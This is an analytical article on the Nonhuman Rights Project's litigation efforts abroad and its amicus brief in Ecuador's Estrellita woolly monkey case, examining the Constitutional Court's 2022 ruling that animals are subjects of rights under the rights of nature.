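# The Nonhuman Rights Project outside the United States and the Estrellita ruling in Ecuador

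## What is the Nonhuman Rights Project, and what has it done outside the United States?

The Nonhuman Rights Project is an American non-profit organisation, founded by the lawyer Steven M. Wise, that asks courts to recognise legal rights for individual animals. Most of its lawsuits concern chimpanzees and elephants in the United States. Its most consequential work abroad was a brief to the Constitutional Court of Ecuador in the case of Estrellita, a woolly monkey who died in a zoo four weeks after officials took her from a private home. In January 2022 the court held that individual wild animals have rights under Ecuador's constitution, which grants rights to nature. By then the organisation had spent about eight years looking for legal opportunities in other countries, mostly with little success in court.

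The organisation's method comes from its American cases. Prosin and Wise (2014), in *The Nonhuman Rights Project*, describe seven years of preparation before it filed its first suits, in New York in December 2013, for four captive chimpanzees. The suits asked for habeas corpus, a court procedure for challenging an unlawful detention and obtaining release. Nine specialists in chimpanzee cognition, citing more than 400 articles, gave evidence that chimpanzees are self-aware and autonomous. The organisation argued that habeas corpus protects the liberty of autonomous beings, so a court should treat a chimpanzee as a person at least for this procedure.

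The organisation uses autonomy as a starting point and does not claim that animals without it should have no rights. Shtiegman reports in *The Nonhuman Rights Project in Israel* that Wise told law students autonomy is sufficient but not necessary for personhood. Wise also gave a tactical reason for starting with chimpanzees: the United States has few of them, so few people have a stake in keeping them, whereas a case for a cow would meet far more opposition. The organisation does not ask for the full set of human rights either. Wise compared his clients to children, who cannot vote or marry but still have a right to bodily liberty.

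### The legal terms

A legal person is any being or entity, human or not, that the law regards as capable of having rights or duties. Companies and ships are legal persons, as are certain Hindu idols in India. Latin American courts more often use the term "subject of rights", meaning a being or entity that the law treats as holding rights of its own. The two ideas largely overlap, and the Nonhuman Rights Project often reports rulings about subjects of rights as rulings about personhood.

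Articles 71 to 74 of Ecuador's 2008 constitution grant rights to nature itself. Article 71 gives nature, or Pacha Mama, the right to "integral respect for its existence" and to the maintenance and regeneration of its life cycles, and it lets anyone call on the authorities to enforce those rights. The article does not mention individual animals, which left room for the dispute over Estrellita.

The Nonhuman Rights Project had no client in the Ecuadorian case. It took part by submitting an amicus brief, which is a written argument given to a court by someone who is not a party to the case.

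### Working groups and planned lawsuits

Prosin and Wise announced the foreign programme in 2014, targeting Switzerland, Argentina, England, Spain, Portugal and Australia. In common-law countries, where judges develop much of the law through their own decisions, they expected to look for a lawsuit. They thought legislation or a referendum was more promising in civil-law countries, where judges mainly apply codes.

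Shtiegman, in *Building An International Nonhuman Rights Movement*, describes how this worked in practice. A local lawyer would contact the organisation and gather colleagues, who then researched a standard set of questions (does "legal person" mean a holder of rights here? who can use habeas corpus?) and reported back. Around 2017 the European and Turkish projects had these aims:

| Country | Legal system | Aim |
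|---|---|---|
| France | Civil law | An administrative-court action for legal personhood |
| Portugal | Civil law | Wording for legislation and the constitution |
| Spain | Civil law | A Civil Code amendment moving animals from "things" to "sentient beings", then constitutional change |
| Sweden and Finland | Civil law, with Nordic features | Wording for legislation and the constitutions |
| Switzerland | Civil law | Another foundation's ballot initiative on primate rights in Basel-Stadt |
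| Turkey | Civil law | Legislation on legal personhood |
| United Kingdom | Common law | Research on whether "persons" could include animals |

The British group faced a discouraging precedent from 2015, when an English court struck out a claim on behalf of two dogs because a dog could neither give instructions for a claim nor be liable for a court's orders. None of these countries appears in the account of the organisation's litigation that opens *Amicus Curiae*, the brief that the Harvard Animal Law & Policy Program and the Nonhuman Rights Project filed in Ecuador in late 2021. The account lists habeas corpus cases that the organisation "has litigated or is preparing to litigate" in four American states, India and Israel, plus an amicus brief in Colombia. The Indian and Israeli cases seem to have been only in preparation.

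In Israel the organisation worked with students and lawyers at a Tel Aviv University legal clinic, and Wise lectured at most of the country's law faculties in April 2018. Israeli law already lets animal welfare groups sue on behalf of animals, which removes an obstacle that stops many cases elsewhere. The group considered a habeas corpus petition to the Supreme Court, but Shtiegman says that a Supreme Court ruling is almost impossible to appeal and that the 1940 ordinance on habeas corpus uses a word for "person" that is awkward to translate into Hebrew.

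India looked more promising still. In the *Nagaraja* case of 2014, about bull-taming events, its Supreme Court had declared that all animals have rights. In 2018, Wise and Kevin Schneider, the organisation's executive director, met the judge who wrote that ruling and joined a meeting in Delhi about a possible suit on behalf of an elephant. Before they could bring one, Schneider recounts in *The Case of Laxmi the Elephant and Animal Rights in India*, a mahout (an elephant handler) petitioned for habeas corpus to get back an elephant, Laxmi, whom the authorities had moved to a rehabilitation centre. The High Court of Delhi ruled against him in *Saddam vs. Union of India and Ors* (2020). It did not decide whether habeas corpus can apply to an elephant, but found that a forest preserve met Laxmi's needs better than the city did, and that her rights came before the mahout's if the two conflicted.

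Schneider counted this as good news, since the court had rejected an owner's attempt to recover an animal and had not ruled out a petition for an animal's freedom. That is a fair reading, though the decision gave the organisation no positive authority for using habeas corpus. He also acknowledged the limits of *Nagaraja*, which the later Ecuador brief cites simply as support. He thought a decision that gives rights to both elephants and fleas would probably do little even for elephants.

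The organisation planned to assist with an Indian suit in 2021. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) still listed cases in preparation in India, Israel and Argentina, and its *NhRP General Factsheet 2022* (2022) said its Indian and Israeli colleagues were "set to file" within months. Neither suit seems to have reached a court. Davis's *Mountain in New Zealand, canaries in Argentina recognized as rights-holders*, a survey from early 2025 by one of the organisation's attorneys, mentions no such filing and describes the work as "concentrated in the US". The Hawaii Supreme Court has since agreed to hear the organisation's case for two zoo elephants, according to the ABA Journal's *Hawaii Supreme Court will hear case seeking freedom for elephants*. Choplin's *The NhRP in Hong Kong, Malaysia, and India* describes visits to Hong Kong and Malaysia in 2018, which consisted of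 talks and meetings.

Judges and litigants abroad have also used the American cases without the organisation's help. Laxmi's mahout cited a New York court's order for a hearing on Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo. In Pakistan, the chief justice of the Islamabad High Court cited Happy's case in 2020 when he ruled that animals have legal rights. Davis says the court did this of its own accord.

### Sandra and Cecilia in Argentina

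Another group, AFADA (an association of officials and lawyers for animal rights), brought the two best-known Argentine cases. It modelled them on the Nonhuman Rights Project's suits.

Sandra was an orangutan in the Buenos Aires zoo. In December 2014 a federal criminal court described animals as subjects of rights, and in October 2015 a city judge declared Sandra a nonhuman person in an amparo, a general action for protecting constitutional rights. An appeal court removed that declaration in 2016 and ordered better care at the zoo instead of a transfer. It noted that legal scholars disagreed about whether animals could be persons. Sandra later moved to a sanctuary in Florida. Davis writes that courts recognised her as a person and that she went to a sanctuary, but omits the appeal.

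Cecilia's case is the stronger precedent. In November 2016 Judge María Alejandra Mauricio granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee in the Mendoza zoo, declared her a "nonhuman subject of rights" and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. Argentine law had no procedure for reviewing an animal's captivity, so the judge adapted habeas corpus, the closest one available. At the time of the Ecuador brief, this was the only habeas corpus order anywhere that had freed an animal and had not been overturned.

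### Chucho in Colombia

A few months later, Colombia's courts faced the same procedural gap and eventually reached the opposite result. Chucho, a spectacled (Andean) bear, had spent his whole life in captivity. The regional environmental authority kept him for about 18 years in the Río Blanco reserve near Manizales, first with his sister and then, after her death, alone. In June 2017 the authority moved him to the zoo in Barranquilla, which is almost at sea level. The petitioner said this cut his space from more than 2,500 square metres to about 200. The authority replied that it had moved him for his welfare, and admitted that his diet in the reserve had been mostly dog food.

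Luis Domingo Gómez Maldonado, a Colombian law professor, filed for habeas corpus that month. Choplin's *Nonhuman Rights in Colombia* says that Gómez Maldonado modelled the petition on the organisation's chimpanzee suits. A court in Manizales refused it, ruling that animals have no fundamental rights. On 26 July Judge Luis Armando Tolosa Villabona of the Supreme Court reversed that decision and granted habeas corpus. He asked why living, sentient beings could not be subjects of rights if companies, which are legal fictions, can be. He gave the zoo and four public bodies 30 days to arrange a move to semi-captivity, preferably back at Río Blanco.

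The order lasted three weeks. The foundation that runs the zoo filed a tutela, Colombia's action for protecting fundamental rights, arguing that the ruling had violated its right to due process. Two other chambers of the Supreme Court agreed. So when the case reached the Constitutional Court, the formal question was whether a judge had violated the foundation's right to due process.

Wise addressed that court by video in August 2019, at its invitation. He argued that personhood is not a biological category, that not every species has to qualify, and that those that do can have different rights. The Constitutional Court of Colombia's *Judgement SU016/20* (2020) also tabulates the views of ten other speakers on animals' legal status. Nine thought animals could be subjects of rights, but only five thought habeas corpus was a suitable way to protect them.

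The judges divided along much the same line. On 23 January 2020 they ruled against Chucho by seven votes to two, and the majority gave two main reasons:

- Habeas corpus exists to restore the freedom of a person whom someone has detained arbitrarily or unlawfully. Talk of Chucho's liberation was "only a simile" for a different kind of dispute.
- Chucho was in lawful captivity, with the approval of the environmental authorities. The real argument was about his welfare there, and nobody proposed releasing him into the wild, where he could not have survived.

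The majority also objected that habeas corpus was impractical for this case. A Colombian judge must decide habeas corpus within 36 hours, and the remedy is immediate release. Choosing a home for an ageing captive bear takes expert examinations, a search for suitable places and some follow-up, and the zoo could not properly defend itself in so short a procedure.

Because the court found the procedure wrong, it declined to examine the zoo's separate complaint that Judge Tolosa had wrongly treated an animal as a subject of rights. The judgment therefore decided less than its publicity suggests. The heading of the Constitutional Court of Colombia's *Report No. 03* (2020), an official summary, states that the right to freedom "cannot be predicated to animals", and the Nonhuman Rights Project's *NhRP Commends Dissenting Opinion in Colombian Nonhuman Rights Case* also reports a denial of legal personhood.

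Judge Diana Fajardo Rivera had written the original draft, which would have reached the opposite result. When most of her colleagues rejected it, she gave up the case and dissented. The majority had found that Colombian law offered no procedure designed for questioning the welfare of animals in lawful captivity. Fajardo argued that when a constitutional judge finds a legal duty but no way to enforce it, the judge has to adapt an existing procedure. Habeas corpus had long been adapted in this way, she said, including in the 1772 English case that freed the enslaved James Somerset. She thought Chucho had a right to "animal freedom", meaning conditions that let him behave as fully as possible like a bear. She did not claim that this equalled human liberty, or that he should live without human care. Since the evidence did not show whether the reserve or the zoo was better for him, she proposed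 a technical committee to find out. The other dissenter, Alberto Rojas Ríos, agreed that animals have basic rights but shared the majority's view that habeas corpus was the wrong way to enforce them.

The Nonhuman Rights Project answered the majority nearly two years later, in its Ecuador brief with the Harvard Animal Law & Policy Program. They answer the first reason by arguing that courts once said the same of enslaved people, women and Indigenous peoples, whom the law also treated as things until somebody brought a case. They answer the second by arguing that a lawfully held human prisoner also loses a habeas corpus case, but only after a judge has looked at the detention. The majority had assumed that a human's confinement always raises a question of liberty and an animal's never does. They say little about the practical objection except that human cases are not always simple either.

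The second reply is the best of these, because habeas corpus is supposed to test whether a detention is lawful. The brief is weakest on the practical objection. Even Fajardo, who wanted Chucho to win, did not think the court knew enough to choose between the reserve and the zoo, and the brief does not explain how a judge could have made that choice in 36 hours.

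## What happened to Estrellita, and what did the brief ask the court to do?

Ana Burbano, a librarian in the Ecuadorian city of Ambato, took in Estrellita when the monkey was a month old and kept her at home for 18 years. Burbano called herself Estrellita's "mother and caregiver" and said the monkey had picked up the family's habits and communicated with gestures and sounds. Burbano did not have the official authorisation that Ecuadorian law requires to keep a wild animal.

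### Seizure and death

The case began with an anonymous complaint, according to the Constitutional Court of Ecuador's *Final Judgement No. 253-20-JH/22* (2022). Police and environment ministry officials went to the house in September 2018 and saw a monkey on the terrace, but could not be sure of the species. On 10 September 2019, ministry staff took photographs showing that she was a woolly monkey, which Ecuador lists as endangered. The next day officials came with a search warrant and a special operations group. Burbano repeatedly refused to hand Estrellita over, so officers restrained Burbano while ministry staff took the monkey.

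They moved Estrellita straight to the San Martín zoo in Baños. A vet, Nixón Manuel Núñez, found her underweight and malnourished, with worn teeth, patches of missing hair and a possible fungal infection. The ministry planned to keep her in quarantine, change her diet and then send her to a wildlife centre in eastern Ecuador, where her species lives. On 3 October Núñez reported that her health was improving. She died on the morning of 9 October.

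Burbano's lawyers blamed Estrellita's death on the abrupt separation from her home, and asked for a declaration that the ministry and the zoo's owner were responsible. The ministry relied on Núñez's necropsy report, which gave the cause as cardiorespiratory arrest following lung, kidney and liver problems. He wrote that such conditions build up over years in confiscated animals, and listed poor nutrition, stress, confinement and mistreatment among the causes. That would put most of the blame on the years in Burbano's home. The malnutrition he recorded after the seizure supports his account, but he was hardly a detached witness, since he had been monitoring her recovery at the zoo. Even if she had been ill for a long time, the move could still have hastened her death. The Constitutional Court later found too little evidence to settle the matter.

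Two dates in the judgment are wrong. One paragraph puts the seizure in 2009, and a lower-court ruling quoted in the judgment puts Estrellita's death on 9 September 2019, two days before the seizure. Both errors also appear in the Spanish original, the Constitutional Court of Ecuador's *Sentencia No. 253-20-JH/22* (2022), so the translator did not introduce them. The official record of the seizure and a 2020 order by the same court both give the date as 11 September 2019. Núñez's necropsy report gives Estrellita's time in quarantine as 23 days, although 28 days passed between the seizure and her death. He probably counted from 16 September, when the ministry formally ordered that she be held in a management centre, five days after taking her to one.

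### Two defeats in the lower courts

On 6 December 2019, nearly two months after Estrellita died, Burbano petitioned for habeas corpus, asking a judge to order the ministry to give her a licence and return Estrellita at once. Burbano argued that Estrellita was in a cage for the first time, away from those she regarded as her family. She also argued that Estrellita could never join a group of woolly monkeys, because she might carry human, dog or cat viruses.

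The court in Baños summoned Burbano to a first hearing on "Tuesday" 9 December, but the 9th was a Monday. The court's correction reached her on the 10th, nine minutes after the hearing was due to start. Nobody appeared for her, so the judge closed the case. The provincial court annulled that decision in January 2020. At the new hearing, on 21 February, Burbano's lawyers said they had learned only that day that Estrellita was dead. They now asked for a second necropsy, the return of the body, a declaration that Estrellita's right to life had been violated, and a protocol for future seizures of live animals.

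The Baños court denied the petition on 26 February. It held that the seizure was lawful, that the law did not allow Estrellita's return, and that filing the petition two months after her death was an attempt to mislead the judge. The provincial court dismissed Burbano's appeal on 10 June. It reasoned that the rights of nature belong to humanity and not to one person. It also relied on the Colombian ruling against Chucho, quoting the official summary, which overstates that ruling.

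The provincial judges also found it inconceivable that Burbano had not known of the death, because the zoo was open to the public. They criticised the ministry for knowing and not telling the court, and asked the body that oversees the judiciary to investigate both sides. It seems plausible that Burbano did not know in December, because Estrellita had been in quarantine at the zoo, where visitors were unlikely to have seen her, and the ministry's formal report of the death is dated 28 January 2020. Two weeks before that report, the ministry fined Burbano $3,940 and ordered Estrellita's confiscation, although she had been dead for three months.

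Ecuador's Constitutional Court can select finished cases to set precedent that courts and authorities must follow in later cases. On 22 December 2020, a panel of three judges voted two to one to select Estrellita's case because the court had never ruled on whether an animal could be a subject of rights. The case was assigned by lot to Judge Teresa Nuques. Burbano had filed a separate constitutional action against the lower-court rulings. The Constitutional Court of Ecuador's *Sentencia 810-20-EP/24* (2024) rejected it because the court had already set those rulings aside.

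### The brief's five requests

The court received seven amicus briefs. Kristen Stilt and Macarena Montes Franceschini of Harvard wrote one of them with Wise and Schneider of the Nonhuman Rights Project, and dated it 28 November 2021. The Nonhuman Rights Project credits two students, Marianné Núñez Núñez and Raquel Cerezo Martínez, with assisting them. They asked the court to:

1. accept the two organisations as interested third parties;
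2. recognise that nonhuman animals can be subjects of rights;
3. recognise that habeas corpus can be appropriate for nonhuman animals;
4. recognise that nonhuman animals are subjects of rights protected by the rights of nature;
5. order the relevant government bodies to create protocols to guarantee those rights.

None of these requests asked for a remedy for Estrellita herself, and their wording is fairly cautious. Requests 2 and 3 state only that animals *can* have rights and that habeas corpus *can* suit them. Request 4 goes further by treating animals as already having rights under the constitution. The requests rest on two arguments, one about what woolly monkeys are like and one about what the constitution means, and either could succeed without the other.

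### The argument from cognition

The Harvard Animal Law & Policy Program and the Nonhuman Rights Project say that a judge in a habeas corpus case for an animal has to ask first whether this kind of animal can use the procedure at all, and then whether the particular detention is lawful. They deal mainly with the first question. To answer it, they list eight standards that, in their view, high court judges around the world use when deciding whether to change outdated law: wisdom, justice, right, ethics, fairness, policy, shifting social norms and the "surging reality of changed conditions". They argue that a rule denying rights to every animal fails these standards.

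"Around the world" exaggerates, since all the judgments they cite in setting out the eight standards come from New York's highest court. Their main example from elsewhere is a Connecticut decision of 1882, which they call "People v. Hall". Its real name is *In re Hall*, and it was the first American ruling that a woman could practise law, as Legal History Blog's *Berger on Connecticut's First Woman Lawyer* (2006) confirms. The court had to decide whether a statute that allowed qualified "persons" to be admitted as attorneys included Mary Hall, although the legislators who first passed it had not been thinking of women.

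The brief quotes the court's remarks on gradual social progress in *In re Hall*, and the case shows that a legal word can come to cover people its drafters never had in mind. But Chief Justice Park also had narrower reasons, which the brief leaves out. When the legislature revised the statute in 1875, women were already practising law, and it kept the word "persons". The statute printed next to it used the same word, and a woman already held an office under it. One judge still dissented, arguing that courts should follow the legislature rather than go ahead of it.

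So *In re Hall* helps most where the existing wording plainly fits the newcomer. In Ecuador the relevant wording is article 89 of the constitution, under which habeas corpus restores the freedom of "anyone" unlawfully deprived of it and protects the life and physical integrity of "persons deprived of freedom". "Anyone" might cover a monkey, but "persons deprived of freedom" is harder to apply to one. Silvina Pezzetta and Pablo Suárez, two Argentine law teachers, quoted the article in their own brief. The Harvard and Nonhuman Rights Project brief does not discuss the article.

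The New York standards carry limited weight in a civil-law country for a similar reason. The passages quoted are largely about judges' power to remake the common law, whereas an Ecuadorian court has to start from the constitution and the statute on constitutional remedies. A constitutional court that makes binding precedent has more freedom than an ordinary civil-law judge, and it could treat the standards as policy reasons. But they would give it little help in choosing an outcome, because they can support either one. According to the brief, the majority and the dissent in Chucho's case both used such standards "in different ways". The Constitutional Court left the standards out of its summary of the brief. The order that freed Cecilia, which the brief also cites, was better authority for Ecuador because it came from another civil-law country.

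The evidence about woolly monkeys is more interesting. Stella de la Torre, a dean at San Francisco de Quito University, had already told the trial court that woolly monkeys remember their habitat and use mental maps of their regular routes. She added that they live in large cooperative groups, and that some expose themselves to hunters to help injured companions. Pablo Stevenson, a Colombian biologist who has spent about 48 months in the field with them, contributed a statement made up mostly of observations:

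- When a young juvenile cries, only its mother responds, which suggests that the monkeys recognise one another's calls.
- After one mother died, two adult males carried her infant and helped her across difficult gaps between trees.
- When a large male named Tostao injured his leg, a younger male approached slowly, held the leg gently and groomed him. The group moved much more slowly than usual that day.
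- In 1990 park staff gave Stevenson a captured young monkey, Choyo, who became attached to a colleague as if she were his mother. Stevenson tried to leave Choyo near a wild group and walked back by another trail, only to find that the monkey had reached the camp first, through forest he had never been in before.

These are single incidents, and Stevenson sometimes reads a good deal into them, such as empathy. The evidence is much thinner than what the Nonhuman Rights Project gathered for its chimpanzees, and neither scientist's quoted evidence describes Estrellita herself. Choyo's story comes closest to hers. It supports the claim that woolly monkeys are intelligent, but also Burbano's claim that a hand-reared one would suffer when separated from her. Still, Judge Nuques later said that the brief "shook" her, according to the Harvard Animal Law & Policy Program's *Estrellita Amicus Life-Changing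 for Ecuadoran Judge* (2025).

From this evidence, the brief concludes that woolly monkeys should have at least a right to bodily liberty. It calls the monkeys' abilities "sufficient" for seeking habeas corpus but says that none of them is required. This leaves open the possibility that other animals qualify, as Wise liked to do, but it gives the court no rule for deciding whether a parrot or a frog does.

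### The argument from the constitution

The brief's constitutional argument starts from article 71 and does not depend on how intelligent an animal is. Besides giving rights to nature, the article requires the state to promote respect for "all the elements that form an ecosystem". The brief infers that nature, in the legal sense, includes particular rivers, forests and animals. Constitutional Court rulings gave this reading some support. In a 2015 case, the court had said that article 71 protects nature's elements as well as the whole, and in a 2021 case about mangroves, it had described nature as a network of interdependent living and non-living elements. A lower court in Quito had even held in 2019 that fighting cocks were subjects of rights.

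The authors then argue that a species consists of individuals, so where few are left, the fate of one affects all of them. Only two northern white rhinos remain, both female. Fewer than ten jaguars survive in Ecuador's Chongón-Colonche mountains, so killing one would remove more than a tenth of them. Woolly monkeys breed slowly, and losing a female also means losing the young she would have had.

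Finally, the brief argues that if a single animal did not count as part of nature, people could hunt or capture animals one at a time without ever violating articles 71 to 74. Courts would have to decide how many animals it takes before the rights apply, "Two? Ten? 100?" Any such number would be arbitrary, so the brief proposes protecting each animal. Montes Franceschini and Stilt (2023), in *Estrellita the Woolly Monkey and the Ecuadorian Constitutional Court*, later wrote that the court would have faced this "impossible question" of number if it had excluded individuals.

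The text of article 71 supports them less than they suggest. Its first paragraph gives rights to nature. The phrase about elements comes in a later paragraph about what the state should promote, and the state can promote respect for something that has no rights. The phrase also covers too much, because if being an element of an ecosystem were enough to make something a subject of rights, every stone in a river would be one. The point about numbers is good against a rule that ignores single animals, but a court could answer it by holding that killing even one jaguar violates the rights of the *species*, which would stop the hunter without giving the jaguar any rights.

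The main trouble with the argument is that most of it protects an animal for the sake of its species. It would do little for one animal of a common species, or for one too old to breed. It also fits Estrellita badly, because her species had already lost her, and any young she might have had, when somebody took her from the forest as an infant. By 2019 she was an adult, and Burbano herself thought Estrellita could never live with other woolly monkeys, so it made little difference to the species whether she lived in a house or a zoo. The argument does include the claim that each element of nature has intrinsic value, which could protect Estrellita for her own sake. But it then turns to the need to protect every species, including ugly and useless ones, without explaining why each member has the same value. A judge would have to go back to the argument from cognition for a clear reason to care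 about what happened to Estrellita in the zoo.

### No return to a private home

The authors wanted Burbano to be able to use habeas corpus, but they opposed granting what she had asked for. They wrote that Estrellita "did not belong with a human family" because the law bars private individuals from keeping wildlife. The Harvard Animal Law & Policy Program's *Ecuador’s Constitutional Court Urged to Recognize Animals As Rightsholders* (2021), a joint press release, argues that people should not keep wild animals as pets, but that Estrellita should have been able, before she died, to challenge her detention in a zoo or anywhere else, through a representative.

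They argued that the environmental authority should have examined Estrellita's circumstances before putting her in the zoo, especially the fact that she had grown up entirely among humans and needed specialised care. They also invoked article 72, which gives nature a right to restoration. They interpreted this right to include returning an animal to its habitat and community when that is possible and experts recommend it.

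The brief does not say where Estrellita should have gone. It rules out Burbano's home, and a return to the forest may well have been impossible after 18 years among people. That leaves a sanctuary or a specialised centre, and the ministry had planned to move her to another centre after quarantine. If she had lived, a habeas corpus judge would have had to choose between such places, the practical problem the Colombian court had raised over Chucho.

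## What did the court decide, and what did it refuse?

On 27 January 2022 the Constitutional Court of Ecuador held, by seven votes to two, that animals are subjects of rights and that the rights of nature protect them. It also found violations of Estrellita's own rights to life and integrity, but refused habeas corpus. Judge Nuques, who drafted the judgment, considered in turn whether the rights of nature can protect a single wild animal, whether anyone violated them in Estrellita's case, and which court procedures can enforce them.

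### From nature to a single monkey

The court's answer to the first question runs as follows:

1. Nature is a subject of rights and has intrinsic value. People may use it as a means only if they also respect it as an end in itself.
2. Nature shares this status with "all its members, elements and factors". The court had already recognised mangroves, rivers and a forest as holders of rights.
3. An individual animal is one of these elements. Ecologists divide nature into levels that run from the organism up to the biosphere, and the organism is the basic unit. It has a value of its own, so the law should protect it mainly as an individual, and not only for its use to people or ecosystems.
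4. States and companies are subjects of rights without being human. Animals can be too, but their rights differ from human rights.
5. The constitution's list of nature's rights is open, so courts can recognise rights that it does not mention.

To support the view that individual animals have value, the judges quoted the Colombian judgment that the provincial court had used against Burbano. That judgment ruled against Chucho, but it accepts that the law protects animals as individual sentient beings.

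The weakest part of the argument is the move from nature's value to each animal's value. The judges wrote that they could not recognise intrinsic value in nature as a whole and deny the same value to its elements. But a whole can have a value that its parts lack, just as a library may be worth preserving even if some of its books are worthless. Like the brief's version, the argument also applies to much more than animals. The judges counted water, air, land and light among nature's elements, and did not explain what rights light could have.

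Common animals qualify as protected elements, even though one of the judges' examples is "a wild animal whose species is threatened". The judges later wrote that neglecting individuals does harm even when the species is not endangered, and their final list of holdings covers animals in general.

The open list matters because articles 71 to 74 do not mention an animal's freedom of movement or its right to behave naturally. Judge Carmen Corral, who dissented, pointed to article 10, which makes nature the subject of "those rights recognized by the Constitution". That wording sounds more like a closed list, and the majority did not address it.

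### Sentience and the two principles

The judges distinguished two kinds of sentience. In the broad sense, anything that perceives and responds to stimuli is sentient, including a plant that grows towards water. Sentience in the strict sense is the capacity to experience stimuli as pain or pleasure, and they held that it requires a central nervous system. Many animals lack one, so courts have to look at each species separately.

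It is unclear what follows from this. The court did not make strict sentience a condition for having rights, which would have been hard to reconcile with its earlier recognition of the rights of rivers. Under the judgment's wording, even a sponge, which has no nervous system, is a subject of rights. The judges concluded only that species with different characteristics need different protection.

One of the court's two rules of interpretation, the interspecies principle, is that an animal's rights depend on the characteristics and needs of its species. An Andean condor and a pink Amazon river dolphin both have a right to food, but the condor scavenges and the dolphin mainly eats fish, so protecting that right means different things for each. Some rights, such as a right to the conservation of migration routes, make sense only for certain species.

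Under the principle of ecological interpretation, courts must interpret animal rights in light of natural interactions between living things, including competition, parasitism and predation. A jaguar that kills a monkey does not violate the monkey's right to life. Officials must also consider each animal as part of a population, a community and an ecosystem. They may control animal populations when there are scientific reasons to do so, especially to eliminate invasive species.

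This deals with an old objection to animal rights, that a right to life would oblige the state to protect prey from predators. But the judges applied the same principle to people. They reasoned that humans are omnivorous predators, so the law cannot forbid them to eat other animals, and hunting, fishing and animal husbandry are therefore legitimate. They said domestication can also be legitimate, whether for protection, pest control, transport, work, clothing or recreation. Depending on the circumstances, these activities may fall under article 74, which gives people a right to benefit from natural resources.

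The court's appeal to biology is weak. The fact that people can eat animals does not mean they need to, and one of the court's own footnotes lists plants and fungi alongside animals as sources of essential amino acids. Cattle farming also has little in common with the predation that keeps a forest in balance. Article 74 is a firmer basis for the exception, since it is at least in the constitution. The judges probably wanted an exception because the judgment would otherwise have put all livestock farming in doubt. They did require that the treatment of animals not be abusive or disproportionate, which leaves some room to challenge the worst treatment of farm animals.

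### The rights of wild animals

The court defined wild animals as those that people have not domesticated and that live in an ecosystem into which people have not introduced them. A rat that sailors carried to an island would not count. Wild animals have:

- a right to exist, which the court called their main right and which forbids people to drive a species to extinction
- a right to freedom from hunting, fishing, capture, captivity, trafficking and trade
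- a right to the free development of their behaviour, both instinctive and learned, which the state must promote and nobody may obstruct
- a right not to undergo domestication or "humanization", which means making an animal adopt human habits of dress, food, hygiene or housing.

Elsewhere the judges added rights to life, physical and psychological integrity, health, habitat and suitable food. However, the right to be free from hunting and fishing has an exception for legitimate human uses, so it still allows quite a lot of fishing. How much the right protects animals will depend on how broadly later courts read that exception.

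### What went wrong for Estrellita

The judges divided Estrellita's life into three stages: the years in Burbano's house, the seizure, and the weeks in the zoo.

The court criticized the 18 years Estrellita spent in the house. She had been malnourished, and nobody had tried to return her to the wild, although passers-by could see her from outside. The court thought this could plainly count as a violation of her rights, but said it could not declare one for this period because the purpose of habeas corpus limited its review. Instead, it set minimum conditions for anyone who keeps a wild animal. The animal must have adequate food and water, suitable shelter, freedom of movement, sanitary conditions, enough space and company to behave naturally, and an environment free of violence and fear.

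The court accepted that the ministry had the power to confiscate wildlife. It objected that officials had considered Burbano's offence and had a warrant to enter her home, but had never assessed the monkey. They did not consider a transition period or ask whether a zoo was the right place for an animal so used to people. The judges found no firm evidence that any of this caused Estrellita's death, but they held that the failure to assess her was itself a violation of her integrity, which includes psychological integrity.

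In future, officials who restrict a wild animal's movement must show that the measure has a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and proportionate. They must assess the animal's health, surroundings, attachment to its keepers, aggression and loss of instincts, and look for signs of mistreatment. If they catch someone in the act of committing an offence, they may take the animal first and assess it immediately afterwards. The court preferred life in the wild or, failing that, care from a suitable institution or person. The assessment must also state whether the keeper could qualify for a licence, so the court was more open to private keepers than the brief was.

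The judges could not determine the cause of Estrellita's death, but they were sure that it was not natural. They attributed her poor condition to acts or omissions by both Burbano and the state, and declared violations of her rights to life and integrity. The finding on the right to life concerned its "positive dimension", the duty to protect life rather than the duty not to take it, so the court could make it without knowing exactly what killed her. Still, much of her poor condition dated from the years in the house, a period the judges had just said they could not rule on.

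### Why habeas corpus failed

The court held that a subject of rights must be able to enforce them, and that judges should prefer interpretations that give the constitution practical effect. It found that no provision reserves the rights of nature for one procedure or excludes them from another. The earlier forest and river cases had used the action for protection, Ecuador's general procedure for defending constitutional rights. But that action covers only rights that no other procedure protects, so a judge has to ask which procedure best fits the case.

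The judges also listed several types of habeas corpus from Peruvian case law. One of them, "corrective" habeas corpus, protects a detainee's other rights as well as physical liberty, so it would suit a dispute about an animal's conditions in captivity.

Burbano's petition posed a problem because granting it would have moved Estrellita from one form of captivity to another. The court held that judges must protect the animal's own life, freedom and integrity, whatever the petitioner wants. If they find a wild animal's captivity unlawful, they can order its return to the wild, or a transfer to a sanctuary, a rehabilitation centre or even a zoo. Estrellita could not have gone back to Burbano, whose house was unsuitable, but someone should have considered whether she would be better off outside the zoo.

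By the time of the hearing, however, Estrellita had died and Burbano was asking for her body. The court refused habeas corpus because the case was now about recovering a corpse, and added that only qualified people may handle the remains of such an animal.

That narrow ground leaves habeas corpus available in principle for a living animal, though the judges did not say outright that article 89 covers animals or discuss its phrase "persons deprived of freedom". In the habeas corpus part of the judgment, they did explain what a judge should do on finding an animal's captivity unlawful, which makes sense only if a judge can hear such a case.

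### The orders

The court revoked the lower-court rulings. Since nothing could restore Estrellita's rights, it described the judgment as a form of reparation in itself and gave orders for the benefit of other animals:

| Who | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Environment ministry, with the ombudsman's support | A protocol for protecting wild animals, especially during seizures | 60 days |
| Environment ministry | Binding minimum conditions for keepers and caretakers | 60 days |
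| Ombudsman | A bill on animal rights, drafted with public participation | 6 months |
| National Assembly | Debate and approval of an animal rights law | 2 years from receiving the bill |

### How much the brief mattered

Measured against its five requests, the brief from Harvard and the Nonhuman Rights Project did well:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Accept the organisations as interested third parties | No express answer; the court listed them among the amici |
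| Recognise that animals can be subjects of rights | Granted |
| Recognise that habeas corpus can be appropriate for animals | Accepted by implication, but refused in this case |
| Recognise that animals are subjects of rights protected by the rights of nature | Granted in almost the same words |
| Order protocols to guarantee those rights | Granted, with an order for legislation as well |

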